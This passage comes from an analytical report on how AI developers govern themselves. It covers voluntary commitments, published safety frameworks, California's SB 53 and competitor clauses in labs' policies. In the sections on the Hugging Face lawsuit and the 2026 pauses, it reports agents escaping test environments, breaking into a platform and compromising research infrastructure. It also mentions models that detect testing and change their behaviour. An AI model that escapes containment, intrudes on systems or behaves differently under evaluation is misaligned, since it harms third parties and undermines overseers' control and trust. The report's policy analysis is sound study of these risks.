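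AI developers share some features with Ostrom's communities. The leading companies are few and know one another well, so they could agree on who must take part. But the White House Accord covers only six American companies, and new competitors can appear faster than new nuclear operators could. Companies can write their own safety frameworks and revise them as they learn, although the people who would suffer from a disaster have little say in them. California's law provides one layer of government above the companies. AI companies are less free to organise than nuclear operators were, partly because competition law can restrict the penalties that rivals impose on one another.

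The largest gap is in monitoring and enforcement. The accord's auditors have no common standard, and rival developers have no regular meeting where they see one another's results. A developer that breaks its own framework faces no agreed series of penalties, such as a private warning, then a published finding, then restrictions on sales. If two developers disagree about whether one of them has broken a promise, they have no one to settle the dispute quickly.

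Developers also don't benefit in proportion to what they contribute. A company that spends more on safety helps protect the whole industry's reputation but bears the cost alone. Nuclear operators reduced this problem by linking insurance to ratings. Kierans and colleagues report that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern themselves, not only by whether they meet the legal minimum. Insurers could reward careful AI developers in the same way, but they would need access to reliable assessments.

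Communities did best when the people monitoring a resource were its users or answered to them. This is one of the strongest results in the review, but it needs changing before anyone applies it to AI. In one Nepalese forest, villagers hired and supervised the guards themselves. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no control over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. Villagers want honest guards because they lose their own timber if the forest is depleted.

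AI developers would not bear most of the harm if one of their models helped someone release a pathogen. King and Lenox make a similar point about the chemical industry. It organised to protect its reputation, which it could do by improving its image instead of its factories. They suggest that such industries need "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's performance and have nothing to gain by excusing it. AI monitors would have to answer to the public as well as to the companies they inspect.

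## Published safety frameworks and how far companies follow them

The first public rules for AI, like the chemical industry's first safety code, let each company judge its own compliance. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

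Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the wording changed between the two rounds. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company that was still catching up could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

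METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Most were slow to publish. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) reports that at least twelve companies had published one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

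METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Its online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve of the twenty signatories had clearly kept the promise.

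The gaps remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, told four of them to publish a full framework: Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they had broken no promise, but a developer that fears being the only cautious one still has to consider what they do.

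### Shared topics, different limits

The twelve frameworks mostly cover the same risks. In METR's comparison, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover cyberattacks or malicious software, but only six cover the automation of AI research. Eleven include security for model weights, and nine specify when the company will run its tests. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

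The limits themselves differ much more. The table compares six frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Some companies have since revised theirs, and Anthropic has rewritten its framework.

| Company | Threshold for biological or similar weapons | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones if security is inadequate |
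| OpenAI | Meaningful help to a novice, compared with tools available in 2021 | No release at "High"; halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Help that adds severe expected harm, compared with having no generative AI | The company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" an attack | No release at "high"; stop development at "critical" |
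| Microsoft | Meaningful help to someone with a science education | Pause development and release |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | The model does not meet the criterion for release |

Suppose a new model makes it much easier for a novice to produce a known pathogen than it was in 2021, but only slightly easier than models already on sale do. The model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, but Meta could argue that it does not "uniquely" enable anything. xAI's number is the most precise in the table, but it measures how often the model refuses, so a very capable model could pass if its safeguards held up in the test.

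The companies also differ in who decides. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override that group. The institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes. Anthropic's 2025 policy let its chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" approve a substitute for a missing safeguard if the substitute gave the same level of assurance.

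Google DeepMind's framework may treat security for a dangerous model as adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. If those include rivals' models, one company's lax security could lower the standard another has to meet.

These differences could make joint caution harder. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites laboratory games in which players must together invest enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, their investment collapses, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers also disagree about where the threshold lies, as their frameworks show.

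### Coordination or copying?

Companies could have produced such similar frameworks without trying to coordinate. METR publishes example frameworks for companies to adapt. Governments asked for frameworks at the Seoul summit, and several later wrote the main elements into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "coevolution" between governments and companies. Even a company that ignored its competitors would have had good reasons to publish a framework in 2025.

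Mengesha finds that the frameworks control a single company's releases well but focus on the company itself and treat each type of hazard separately. They have no explicit plan, for example, for a model that copies itself out of a laboratory or for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. A framework that served as a coordination device would be expected to address other companies, for example by stating what its owner will do when a rival crosses a threshold or loses control of a model. One provision that does refer to rivals, a competitor clause in Anthropic's policy, loosens safeguards instead of coordinating a response.

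Copying seems the better explanation for most of the similarity between the frameworks. The similarity is still somewhat useful, because a future standards body could start from a shared list of dangers. But a rival mainly needs to know when a company will stop, and the frameworks differ most on that.

Mengesha proposes a registry to fill the gap. A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for plans that conflict or leave something uncovered. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The plans could remain confidential among the participants to keep them from attackers. Mengesha admits that companies have reasons to resist, because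 vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies keep their promises. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. The commitment to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

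A company received a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched company documents by hand and with an AI search tool. They left out leaks and press reports, so a company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, had the six highest scores. Companies that signed early tended to do better, partly because they had more time. Apple, for example, signed only five months before the cut-off.

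Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17 percent, or about 8 points out of 48. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero, however, means only that the researchers found too little evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. A company may have an excellent programme for catching spies among its staff and good reason to keep it secret. Some signatories also build few models of their own and have little to protect. Scores may also be too high, because some indicators, such as whether a company "advances" privacy or safety research, are easy to satisfy. The 53 percent figure therefore measures how much compliance the companies demonstrated, and their actual compliance could be higher or lower.

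The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to show what they did differently as a result. They also blame vague drafting, which often left it unclear what would count as keeping a commitment.

### Grading the frameworks

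The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert opinion. For its July 2026 index, it collected public evidence on 37 indicators and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall results and the grades for safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
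|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

xAI has a published framework and still ranks below two companies that have none. According to the index, nothing in xAI's procedures connects a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, so the thresholds do not bind the company in practice. The index attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely to Chinese regulation.

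The grades depend heavily on judgement, since each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The evidence stops on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Most importantly, the index grades the quality of a company's rules together with its behaviour, so a company that fully followed a weak framework could score lower than one that sometimes broke a strict one.

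The experts also noted that four of the leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

### When a company must follow its own rule

The most direct replacement is California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and makes a company's own framework legally binding. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. The framework must cover extensive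 use inside the company as well as release to customers. The law also requires reports of certain safety incidents and protects whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The statute lets a developer make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it can. A developer may also change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. Kydland and Prescott recommended a delay before changes take effect, whereas this notice can come after the change, when a rival may already have relied on the old version.

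The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, which earn many times more. A fine of that size would rarely outweigh the gain from an early release, so most of the deterrent has to come from bad publicity, fines for repeated violations, or other lawsuits.

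California also has trouble finding out about breaches. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is more favourable. It argues that the law lets companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and lets the state check their claims while evidence about the risks accumulates. But California had yet to settle some basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be, and the paper agrees that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

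Better inspection may not be enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A company could therefore mislead its rivals even if it published its test results honestly.

Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and could face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

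Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk for a model, including at least one it has not reached, and may continue developing or selling the model only if they find its risks acceptable. Each company decides what counts as acceptable. California requires a company to follow its framework but does not make development or sale conditional on acceptable risk. Signing the European code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

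Signatories to the code give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. As in the American nuclear industry's system, the overseer sees more than the public does. But nuclear executives also saw one another's ratings, while an AI developer in Europe may learn little about its rivals beyond what they choose to release.

### The disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex

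The first alleged breach of the California law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of ignoring its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

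The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop any model at that level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

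OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

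Whichever reading is right, a competitor that studied OpenAI's framework in January could not have been sure what OpenAI would do in February. OpenAI published its interpretation when it released the model, and it had an obvious interest in the answer. Hadfield and Weingast's theory calls for a single authority to settle such disputes, but the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

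Because the framework was public, though, outsiders could at least identify the clause, compare it with the release and force OpenAI to explain itself.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days breaking into the platform. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests, but missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and broke its own internal policies. It also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused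 to give investigators the details.

OpenAI disputes this account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He complained that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had found, and said the company would continue to work with the attorney general. No court has yet tested either account.

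The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not Senate Bill 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported in September that the bill did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said it was a mistake to make its coverage narrower than that of his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

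The two legal grounds create different incentives. A nuisance claim concerns the danger OpenAI created and would be available even if the company had published nothing about safety, whereas the claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what it had said. If courts punish only misleading statements, a cautious lawyer will advise developers to make fewer or vaguer promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, observed that Senate Bill 53 already lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, provided it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

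A required minimum would make that escape harder. Two days after the lawsuit, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Such standards would be closer to a common rule than a dozen frameworks that companies have written for themselves.

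### No comparison group

None of this evidence can show whether published rules restrain developers better than private judgement. Researchers cannot score unpublished policies, so they have nothing to compare with Wang and colleagues' average of 53 percent.

King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside the industry's programme because every large factory had to report its emissions to the government. AI has had no such register. The new incident reports could become one, but the laws that require them also require every large developer to publish a framework. Researchers will therefore start to get comparable data just as the places these laws cover stop having large developers without frameworks. They could still compare large developers with smaller ones that have no duty to publish, or compare the same company before and after it adopts a rule, but in both cases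 differences in size or in the models' capabilities could explain the results.

The California lawsuit may provide a rare look at private rules. If the attorney general has to prove that OpenAI broke its internal policies, those policies and the records of how staff applied them may come out in court. Outsiders could then compare the company's conduct with its private standards. But this evidence would come from a company that the state sued after an accident, and companies whose private rules worked would have no reason to release similar records.

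## What happened to published commitments when rivals did not match them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest AI safety framework and has the longest public record. In September 2023 the company promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise because rivals might not accept the same limits. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

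### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy consisted of conditional commitments. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, were mainly meant to stop people of modest skill from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would stop development and deployment until they were. Anthropic (2026) recalled in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

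Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But the policy also contained an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, explains how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case it would also urge the American government to regulate. The promise to pause already depended on rivals, although many readers thought it was unconditional.

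Anthropic says its commitment to the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but that same month it narrowed the standard, which no longer required the company to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers came mostly from misuse by outsiders and did not depend on theft by staff. A rival could not easily tell whether the company had corrected a mistake in the standard or lowered it to a level the company could meet.

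Anthropic's threshold for automated research came under pressure next. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

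### What replaced it

Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

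Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whether or not its rivals do the same. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now mainly a recommendation to the industry. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to record all critical development work, use AI to search those records for threats, and carry out ambitious security research. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that the models won't cause a catastrophe, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

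Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. Some were easy to achieve, such as launching unconventional security projects, a goal the company had met by April 2026 and replaced with more detailed ones. Other goals required results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers, nearly three months early. Anthropic itself judged that the system met the goal of matching the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses.

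Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models as well as those on sale. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger of models working against the company's intentions. These reports explain why Anthropic considers it justified to continue, an explanation that a promise to pause did not provide by itself.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and the public version omits too much for readers to assess its conclusions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and must protect its confidential information, but they can otherwise publish their criticisms.

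Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Some changes strengthened it, such as the trustees' new power and a duty to disclose every redaction. Another let the company limit access to a fully unredacted risk report to as few as 200 employees, when previously all those with regular clearance were entitled to see it. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without giving rivals advance notice.

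Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets out two situations in which the company would still have to delay. The first applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and clear evidence indicates that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

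In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

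### The first threshold reached under the new policy

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. A company can meet this threshold if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely, even if no single model has replaced its researchers. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally have the same combined effect each year as a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace would produce two ordinary years' progress in one year, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

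Anthropic based this decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's stock-market filings. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the company did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or when it expected them.

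In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who interpreted the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

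Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, given the earlier finding that information about capabilities can intensify a race. But without the evidence, rivals have to trust Anthropic's account of when its own obligations begin.

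It is not even clear what the declaration means for those obligations. The duty to delay applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to develop one. If Anthropic reached the threshold because of its overall pace, it could argue that no current model qualifies. An outsider also needs to know how soon competitors will have such a model, and competitors may be hiding that.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a proactive step and said no safety incident had prompted it.

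### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old promises gave Anthropic a bad incentive to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that one had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. He also thinks one company could not achieve some of the stronger safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and says it would probably require help from national security agencies.

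Anthropic's declaration in November fits Karnofsky's argument. The company was willing to say it had reached the threshold once reaching it no longer implied a pause, and it did not wait for a model that clearly proved it. But the company may also have made the declaration because the document was for investors, and misleading investors can lead to legal trouble. Also, a warning that triggers few burdensome duties is easier to give partly because it achieves less.

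Karnofsky's position is also consistent with his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on conditional commitments, which suggested letting a developer stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. However, some critics recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy would bind the company. They object that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it prefers not to pause. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

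The damage may extend to promises made by other companies. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the industry is reliable, and that each company has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise if the industry is reliable and a 30 percent chance if it is not. The developer then expects any given rival to keep its promise with a probability of 75 percent, which is above the 2/3 threshold for choosing caution in the assurance game.

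If the developer sees one company drop its promise, its estimate of the chance that the industry is reliable falls to 30 percent. It then sees only a 48 percent chance that a different rival will keep its promise, so it rushes, even though that rival has done nothing. This effect depends on the promise having been credible initially. If the developer had started with an estimate of only 25 percent that the industry was reliable, it would have seen a 45 percent chance of a rival keeping its promise and would have rushed anyway.

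Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because this made it more likely that the company would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the danger was real, and a report that admits to a high risk while defending a release would attract much less attention. The change worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

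They became more positive after considering what else Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept the wording and used the exception to avoid pausing. Using the exception would have tempted it to claim it was adding little to the risk, even when it was adding a lot. They thought it better to admit the problem openly and publish more information. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards.

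This argument defends dropping a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but it doesn't show that the company had to promise so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing especially capable models. Anthropic could have done either without rivals doing the same and without losing much of its lead. Both would also have been easier to verify than a judgement about acceptable risk.

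Williams and Freund also argued in March that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined possible legislation, including audits and limits on the pace of development. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

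Amodei also says a company can influence its rivals without waiting for them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a public rule can help a cautious company attract staff, which reduces the disadvantage of being cautious alone. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in believing that his company's strategy works.

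Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's version 3.0 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The AI Safety Index recorded weaker pause pledges at four leading companies, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic caused the others to weaken theirs. OpenAI, for instance, had already added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

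### Competitor clauses as strategies

A promise to be cautious if others are cautious can work well in an assurance game, but rivals need to know when the condition applies and how they will all return to caution if one relaxes a safeguard. The table compares the main clauses on these points. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta entries describe their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since.

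| Company | Condition | Effect | Return to stricter safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Not specified |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, when ahead | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic must delay until the risk is contained | The duty ends when the lead does |
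| Anthropic, version 3.4, with careful rivals | All relevant rivals can show that they have contained the risk | Anthropic must match them | Applies while the condition holds |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, but must stay more protective than the rival | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Others in the field do not adopt similar protections | The company may not adopt its own | Not specified |
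| Meta | Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables an attack | The threshold does not apply | Not specified |

In each case, the company itself decides whether the condition applies. Outsiders can check more of OpenAI's clause than of the others, because a rival's release is public. OpenAI must also confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

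The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 for strictness and a careless rival's score 4. OpenAI could lower its score to 5, but not to 3. If every developer had the same clause, the most careless one would pull the others down to just above its own level. However, OpenAI does not promise to return to 10 if the rival improves.

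Google DeepMind's clause states only that adopting its protections may depend on whether others do the same, without specifying how many companies must fall short or by how much. Rivals therefore cannot predict when Google DeepMind would use the clause, which makes it little more useful for coordination than private judgement.

Meta's threshold doesn't mention competitors but has a similar effect, because Meta's model may no longer be unique after a rival's reckless release. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

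Anthropic's old clause allowed it to relax its safeguards when a rival was careless, whereas one of its new clauses requires more of it when rivals are careful. The difference matters most when developers don't know what their rivals are doing. Two uncertain developers would both keep the stricter safeguards under the old clause, but under the new one each could wait for proof that the other had contained the risk before doing more itself. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

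The new clause also requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, so one secretive company could release Anthropic from the duty to match the rest. If there are four competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of getting such evidence about each, it has a 41 percent chance of getting it about all of them.

Anthropic would slow down under the clause for when it is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this can help if the rival starts pacing once it catches up. But Anthropic asks nothing of the rival in return, and the rival can end the delay by closing the gap. After that, Anthropic has to keep delaying only if the clause about careful rivals applies.

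A rule for returning to caution would also limit the damage from false alarms. Suppose two careful developers each have a 5 percent chance per quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has relaxed its safeguards. If they return to caution after one quarter, both will be cautious about 90 percent of the time.

Anthropic must give some reasons when it relies on its rivals' behaviour. If it considers the industry's risk high and continues partly because others would create that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with competitors. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, its board and trustees must approve the risk report. Outside reviewers can criticise the reasoning, but they do not decide whether a competitor clause applies.

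A stronger clause would leave that decision to someone outside the company. For example, it might let a developer suspend a safeguard only after a joint standards body found that a rival was selling a comparable model without it. The developer would then have to restore the safeguard within 30 days after the body found that the rival had complied.

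## Decisions taken case by case in 2026

Companies can also slow down when no specific rule requires it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all did so in 2026, in several cases after AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. The companies later described some of these decisions in detail, which gives outsiders a rare view of how they make such judgements.

### What the companies paused

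On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a computing service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Outsiders learned of the pause on August 18 from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described it in the past tense. If the pause began with the shutdown, rivals learned of it 29 days after it started. The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1.

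OpenAI based its decision to slow development of Astra on its published framework instead. On August 7, the company warned that the model might be at the "critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would hold development back until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23, found signs of trouble and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, its first pause of the summer. It made this public a week later.

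Anthropic disclosed only on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. RL environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. In the same post, Anthropic disclosed that it had earlier undone three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, in February, and frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month, in April.

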